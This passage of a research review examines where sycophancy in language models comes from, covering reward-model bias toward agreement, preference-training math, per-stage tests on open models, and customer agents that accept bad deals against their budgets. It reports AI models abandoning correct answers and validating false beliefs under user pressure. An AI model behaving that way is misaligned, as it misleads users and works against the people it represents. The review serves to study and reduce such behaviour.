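OpenAI's update is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem, because it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with only the ratings removed. Memory could have contributed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that placing a short profile of the user before a question increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points.

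Another possible cause is a change in ChatGPT's hidden instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have compared the instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as an emergency fix, so those changes may have been part of the repair.

### From ratings to a reward

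Shapira and colleagues work out when a taste for agreement passes from raters to a reward model. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." An answer can agree with this false belief or correct it, and the reward model can learn which kind should score higher only from comparisons between the two.

Suppose raters pick a particular agreeing answer over a particular correction with probability $p$. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap between the two rewards gives

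$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If raters choose agreement 62% of the time, the gap is about 0.5. Shapira and colleagues average this gap over all such pairs and call the average the raters' bias. They prove that the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the bias is positive, assuming unlimited data and ratings that fit the model.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time even when the bias is negative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they each win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the bias is about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

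Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much raters favored agreement in three sets of human ratings. The table shows how agreeable the preferred answer was compared with the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

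When the two answers differed, people therefore chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this agreement was warranted, because the user had said something true. For false claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

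Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, since its users vote on replies to their own messages. But the datasets also differ in their questions and raters, and raters' overall preference for agreement was no stronger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF.

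Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. They also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with true claims could learn to agree in general. The theorem doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes an ideal reward model that learns the right score for each prompt separately. A real reward model has to generalize across prompts, so it could favour agreement with false beliefs more than its raters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not test this because they did not train a model on the human ratings.

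### From a reward to more agreement

With RLHF's usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward times the optimization pressure:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. The pressure, $\beta$, is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues call the starting model the "base" policy, but in their tests it had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

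Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief about muscle 40% of the time, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0, and every correction earns 0.5. At a pressure of 1, the new rate of agreement is

$$\frac{0.4\,e^{1}}{0.4\,e^{1} + 0.6\,e^{0.5}} \approx 0.52$$

The same calculation for other starting rates and pressures gives:

| Agreement at the start | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 10 |
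|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The process can only amplify a tendency that the model already has. At moderate pressure, a model that almost always corrects the user will continue to do so. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the sycophancy they measured was already there after supervised fine-tuning. But strong pressure can turn a rare habit into the usual response, as the last column shows, so finding a little agreement before preference training does not rule out that training as the cause.

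Real answers of the same kind don't all earn the same reward. In general, agreement rises exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}\right]$$

Both averages are over the starting model's answers. At low pressure, this amounts to comparing the average rewards, but at high pressure a few very high-scoring answers can decide the result. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correction in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at a pressure of 0.1 the share of agreeing answers rises from 40% to 41%. At a pressure of 1, that share falls to 10% because the model shifts strongly towards the excellent corrections. A few excellent agreeing answers could have the opposite effect.

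### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. The researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per prompt, then scored them with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

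Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts. The true share could be higher or lower, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers. For one group, they told the model to support the user, which may have made its answers warmer as well as more agreeable, and the warmth may have affected the reward models' scores.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) also measured how often reward models switched from the right answer to a wrong one suggested by the user. On a broad exam benchmark, five reward models switched on 22% to 55% of the questions where they had first favoured the right answer. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters switched less often than one with 0.6 billion from the same family (22% against 35%). Shapira and colleagues found no clear benefit from size, but their three reward models came from different families.

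The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour by having a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the last step of the argument, although the researchers only selected among the model's answers and did not train it further.

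They also compared the same fine-tuned model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning as well, and the public version was more sycophantic. However, they did not report the reward gap for the reward model used to train that version, so the comparison can't show that a preference for agreement caused the increase.

### Taking agreement out of the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from rising is

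$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}]}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at any pressure, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps the rate at 40%. The penalty is meant to change as little else as possible, so it does not reduce the agreement that was there at the start. Calculating it separately for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers suggest one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test this, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to select among answers.

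Agreement is hard to detect reliably. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to remove the part of a reward model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user. On one benchmark, this cut an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's rate of switching to wrong answers from 36.5% to 16%. But it raised the rate for an Allen Institute reward model on maths questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

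According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a similar idea to train GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early measurements of real conversations, it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward signal may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy when its rewards discourage it.

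### Preference training without a human taste for agreement

When an AI judge replaces human raters, its instructions can lead it to favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 such values, picked as likely to increase unwarranted agreement. On average, 39.9% of its answers showed unwarranted agreement, compared with 36.9% under rules favouring the opposite values and 37.9% under a neutral judge. Rules for 20 randomly chosen values increased unwarranted agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

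Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) examined the DPO data for Olmo 3. A judge model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Training on this data raised the share of correct answers Olmo gave up when a user objected from 12% to 32%, although it should have made Olmo less sycophantic if models simply learned the taste for agreement in such data.

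Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small one. The large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains a model to be more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, and Olmo apparently learned this difference even though the answers rarely showed it. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

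Olmo may have learned to follow orders rather than to please. Some of the objections were orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a larger model may be better at following orders. Either way, the increase came from preference training in which human raters had not chosen between the two Qwen models' answers.

### From a false belief to a bad deal

The reweighting formula applies to any behaviour, including an agent's acceptance of a bad offer. But Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, and their evidence about reward models covers only that. The hotel that offered late checkout for $20 in the echoing study said nothing false and was not the customer agent's user. The theory can explain the customer agent's behaviour only with several further assumptions.

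The reward model would have to score accepting the hotel's offer above refusing it. It could do so by generalizing from ratings that favor agreeing with users, because the hotel's messages carry the label that normally marks a user's. But the prompt also states the customer's budget, and a rater who read it should prefer a reply that stays within it. Ordinary chat ratings probably include few such cases, so it is hard to guess whether a reward model would favor agreement or keeping to the budget.

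The starting model would also have to accept such offers at least occasionally, or training would have nothing to amplify. The tendency would then have to persist through any later training, including training with rewards that discourage sycophancy, such as GPT-5's. It would also have to persist when the agent is instructed to get a good price.

A small effect on each reply could add up over a conversation. Suppose a customer agent accepts 10% of the unwanted extras a hotel offers, and accepting earns 0.5 more reward than refusing. At a pressure of 1, training raises the acceptance rate to about 15%. If the hotel offers five such extras and the agent decides on each one independently, the chance that it buys at least one rises from 41% to 57%.

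An agreement penalty would be harder to design for such an agent. It would have to apply only to bad deals, since penalizing all agreement would also discourage the agent from taking a room that suited its customer.

The theory can accommodate the bargaining studies, where the same Qwen model conceded as a seller and held firm as a buyer. The reward gap can differ from prompt to prompt, so preference training could make a model softer in one role and firmer in the other. But the theory is equally compatible with a soft buyer and a firm seller, so it predicts neither pattern until someone measures the reward gap on bargaining prompts. Shapira and colleagues' method could measure this gap, using 64 acceptances and 64 refusals of the hotel's offer in place of the answers about muscle and fat.

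## Measuring agreement at each stage of training

A more direct way to test the usual explanation is to measure agreement in the language model itself, rather than in the reward model, after each stage of training. This requires a checkpoint from every stage, which rules out the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models used in most of the trading and shopkeeping simulations.

Early tests disagreed on whether sycophancy predates preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found it in Google's larger PaLM base models, but instruction tuning made it stronger. The same year, the blogger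 nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Each test used a different company's models, so all three results could be correct for the models tested.

### Three model families and three tests

Yang and colleagues followed three small open models through their training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from a Llama base model. They gave each checkpoint three tests that other researchers had designed.

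SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer. The model answers 500 maths and 500 medical questions, and another model then writes rebuttals that argue for a wrong answer. The mildest rebuttal only says the answer is wrong and gives a different one, while the strongest cites an invented journal article. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

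The second test, by Perez and colleagues, measures the share of replies that side with the user on questions of opinion, so 50% would be neutral. In one item, a language researcher called Mark says he believes in research on interpreting AI models, then asks whether most such research is on the wrong track.

ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in replies to people who want advice or make doubtful assumptions. Some of the questions are Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A judge model checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

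| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
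| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and three of those four involved Olmo 3.

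Supervised fine-tuning had its clearest effect on advice, where it raised the scores by 27 to 35 points. After fine-tuning, the models validated the user in 65% to 84% of replies to general advice questions, compared with 19% when people answered the same questions. The base models' scores are less reliable, because only 15% to 48% of their replies in this test were coherent and relevant enough to keep.

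SmolLM3 went through an extra stage, called mid-training, between its base and SFT checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled its score from the 24.5% measured after mid-training, although the first test seems to show that supervised fine-tuning made models less likely to abandon correct answers.

### What the averages leave out

The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases. Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% after it. The first rate is 92% of the second, but the share of replies that disagreed with the user fell by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. Preference training also accounted for more than a third of the increase in agreement between Tülu 3's base and preference-trained checkpoints (7.2 of 19.9 percentage points).

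Some large changes also cancel out in the averages or are not included in them. On the Reddit posts, preference training increased Olmo 3's share of indirect replies from 66% to 84%, but it reduced the share that accepted the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. The social sycophancy scores in the table include neither measure. Preference training apparently taught Olmo 3 to question the poster's account more often but give less direct advice, so it is hard to say whether the model became more sycophantic overall.

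Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, after preference training, during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check. It isn't clear why such rewards would make a model agree with people's opinions. Neither the usual explanation, preference training, nor the alternative, supervised fine-tuning, accounts for this increase.

### Searching the training data

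Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. For 450 of the opinion questions, they first recorded each model's internal activity when it gave the answer that agreed with the user and when it gave the other answer. They averaged the differences to get a direction in that activity that they associated with sycophancy.

To check the direction, they added it to each model's activity while the model answered 20 people seeking approval, including one who had started writing all work emails in rhyming couplets to win a promotion. A judge model scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised SmolLM3's score from 23.0 to 49.5 and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8, but Olmo 3's barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0.

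The researchers then ran samples of training data through the models and measured how strongly each example activated the direction. The average score was the same for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference data in SmolLM3, higher for SFT data in Tülu 3, and higher for preference data in Olmo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, counting repeated passes, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

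This is much weaker evidence than the test scores, because the highest-scoring data doesn't look sycophantic. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, it consists of maths word problems. In one, a farmer weighs his cows to check a news report, and the answer works out the change in their average weight. High-scoring examples often contained cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". Adding a lot of the direction also made models answer "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was to disagree. The direction may therefore track a positive tone or the word "agree" as much as it tracks sycophancy.

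Counting examples also leaves out the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, which DPO learns from. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues showed that this contrast matters by training Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint to imitate only the preferred answers. Its tendency to give up correct answers rose less than half as much as it did with DPO on the full pairs. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones had at least as large an effect as DPO.

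Blank and colleagues also used a similar measure of internal activity to find the preference pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy. Removing 60,000 of them did not reduce it. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, was enough to produce the full effect. Many pairs seem to contribute a little each, so ranking datasets may not reveal where the tendency comes from.

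Another problem with blaming supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that much of its data consists of answers written by stronger models that had already been through preference training. If such a model learned to validate people because raters liked it, a small model that imitates its answers could pick up the habit without being trained on any ratings. Preference training would then be the original cause, even though the habit appears at the SFT stage.

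Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section and say they can't trace the influence because the stronger models' training is secret. As a preliminary check, they scored about 1,000 pairs of human-written replies to Reddit posts. The replies scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data, and the reply that readers preferred scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. That suggests Reddit readers have little preference for whatever the direction measures. The check doesn't show whether the models that wrote the SFT data had learned sycophancy from their own raters.

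### How firmly an answer is held

All of these scores count how often a model agrees or changes its answer. Yao and colleagues (not the team that tested peacemakers and troublemakers in debates) argue that such a count mixes how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how sure the model was to begin with.

They measure both from the probabilities that a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the option that the user suggests:

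$$\text{firmness} = \ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

The researchers calculate this lead with and without the suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead, and the suggested answer can overtake the model's own only if the push is larger than the original lead.

Suppose a user's claim has a push of 1.5 on two questions:

| Own answer against suggested answer | Lead before | Lead after | Result |
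|---|---|---|---|
| 70% against 10% | 1.95 | 0.45 | Keeps its answer |
| 45% against 25% | 0.59 | −0.91 | Switches |

On the first question, the model's answer is 7 times as likely as the user's before the user's claim and about 1.6 times as likely after it. On the second, the model's answer is 1.8 times as likely before the claim, but the user's answer is 2.5 times as likely as the model's after it. The claim shifts the odds by the same factor on both questions, but a study that counts changed answers would record sycophancy only on the second.

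Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Later training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy on a broad exam benchmark changed by only a few points. A Llama assistant with 8 billion parameters held its answers more firmly than a Llama base model with 70 billion. So when a claim comes with the question, trained assistants change their answers less often than base models do, although the claim pushes them at least as hard. This firmness also makes their wrong answers harder to correct.

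### What base models do and what assistants add

For the main test, the researchers preceded each question with a sentence that attributed an answer to someone, such as the user, a professor or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They also tried a sentence that mentioned one of the options without endorsing it.

Every base model already responded to who was speaking. For example, a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the difference went in the same direction in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. This pattern appears before any assistant training, so deference to a claim in the prompt must begin in pretraining.

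The effect in base models is fairly small, however. Merely mentioning an option shifted answers toward it at least half as much as a professor endorsing it, so part of what looks like deference is a tendency to repeat a letter that appears in the text. The professor's authority added only about 1 to the shift. Later training raised that amount to between 2 and 4 in Olmo 2, Qwen and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama family.

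Giving a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger is also sensible, and a model could learn to do so from ordinary text. Giving the user more weight than the professor, as the small Llama and Qwen base models did, is harder to defend. This preference nearly disappeared in the largest Llama base model and reversed in the largest Qwen one.

In a separate test, the user waited for the model's answer and then objected: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The objection included no reason to change the answer and no alternative. Except for Qwen's less firmly held answers, the base models abandoned no more than 20% of their correct answers at any level of firmness. Every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

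In Tülu 3, the tendency to give in to an objection made without reasons was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In Olmo 2, it grew at every stage. Later training therefore seems to cause this tendency, but the stage that contributes most depends on the model.

When the user's objection named another answer, the assistants switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. For most of the assistants, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent a switch. Olmo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, though Qwen's assistant gave up only about a quarter. Yao and colleagues call this pattern compliance, because a model weighing evidence should give up its firmest answers less often.

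The base models may resist bare objections because they copy an answer from earlier in the dialogue, and the only one available is often their own. When the objection named another letter, the Llama base model switched to it on about half the questions, no matter how firmly it had held its original answer. Copying would explain both results without any real difference in willingness to please. But it can't explain everything, since the Mistral base model kept its firmest answers even when the user named another.

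### Why the studies disagree

Early findings conflicted partly because the studies tested different kinds of deference. Perez and colleagues gave the model the user's opinion before it answered, and base models already defer in that setting. In studies that found the problem in later training, researchers often challenged the model after it had answered.

Differences between the tests help explain why two studies of Olmo 3 reached such different conclusions. Preference training added 20 points to the model's rate of giving up correct answers in Blank and colleagues' test, but only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues'. The objections from Blank's team did not name another answer, while those from Yang's team always did and often included invented evidence. When Blank's team tried naming a wrong answer, every model gave in more often. Half of the challenges from Yang's team also came before the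 question rather than after the model's answer. Olmo 3 already gave in to 60.5% of them after supervised fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase.

For Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training slightly reduced sycophancy. Blank and colleagues then repeated that stage from the same SFT checkpoint, using answers from the two Qwen models that had made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. The rate more than doubled. The prompts were the same as in the original training, so the source of the answers made the difference. Whether preference training causes sycophancy may therefore be too general a question, because the same stage can increase or reduce it depending on the data.

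The hardest conflict to resolve comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested base models and assistants with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggestion from the user, an irrelevant argument and a fake earlier answer. The Llama 3.1 base model switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the assistant. In Olmo 2, the switching rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen was the exception, as its base model switched more often than its assistant. This may be because its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to write some of the pretraining data.

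Yao and colleagues think these results fit theirs, but differences in firmness make the two sets of results harder to reconcile. Base models' answers are not firm, and claims do influence them, so these models should switch answers often, as they did in Yao and colleagues' own experiment. Both teams tested the same base versions of Llama, Olmo 2 and Mistral.

The prompts may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues ended theirs with "Answer:", which made a letter the natural continuation. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter, read the letters' probabilities straight away, and describe no such lead-in. If a base model was about to write something other than a letter, those probabilities might hardly respond to the cue. Kumarappan and Mujoo, whose base models readily gave in to their peers, also used a lead-in. This is a guess, but running the same questions with and without "Answer:"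 would be an easy way to test it.

Gupta and colleagues did find a clear trace of the user's suggestion in the base models' internal activity, and much weaker traces of the other cues. The models may therefore have encoded the suggestion without it affecting their answers, which would make the two studies' findings more consistent.

Findings also conflict on how base models respond to bare objections. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time. In Yao and colleagues' own tests, slightly larger base models mostly kept theirs, except on questions with only two options. Neither result is very secure, because base models were never trained to hold a conversation and researchers improvise one in different ways.

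### From users' questions to an agent's interests

In almost all of these tests, a user asks the model a question. The model never has a budget to protect or a seller to resist. The models that researchers tracked through every stage have at most 8 billion parameters.

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to an agent's situation. They assigned each model a position in a debate, such as that hydroelectricity is a sustainable source of energy. The user then disagreed four times in the same words, without giving a reason. The table shows how often models that started on the assigned side still held that position after the first objection.

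| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 93.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 100% | 99.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 71.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 100% | 97.9% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 89.1% | 100% |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 91.7% | 86.3% |

The base model held its position better in five of the six pairs, but the difference was large only in the two smallest pairs. The larger assistants hardly gave way, which suggests that results from small checkpoints may exaggerate the problem in the models that companies would use to negotiate. The base models also tended to repeat the same reply from the second turn to the fifth, so their firmness doesn't show that they could negotiate.

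The study can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training, but it shows that changing the prompt can make a large difference without further training. When Hong and colleagues told the small Qwen assistant to reason as a person called Andrew, it held its position for an average of 4.02 turns out of five instead of 0.83. Clearer role prompts had helped much less with the worst of the customer agents that echoed their sellers, but those agents had to bargain as well as hold a position.

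Bargaining involves both kinds of pressure that Yao and colleagues distinguish. The hotel makes a claim when it calls $175 a good price for the area, and it objects when it answers a refusal with "Are you sure?" If their results carry over, pretraining would explain part of the agent's response to the claim, and later training would explain most of its response to the objection. Stating the budget more clearly might then make the agent firmer at the start but have little effect once the hotel objects and names its own price. Nobody has tested this on checkpoints from successive stages of training.
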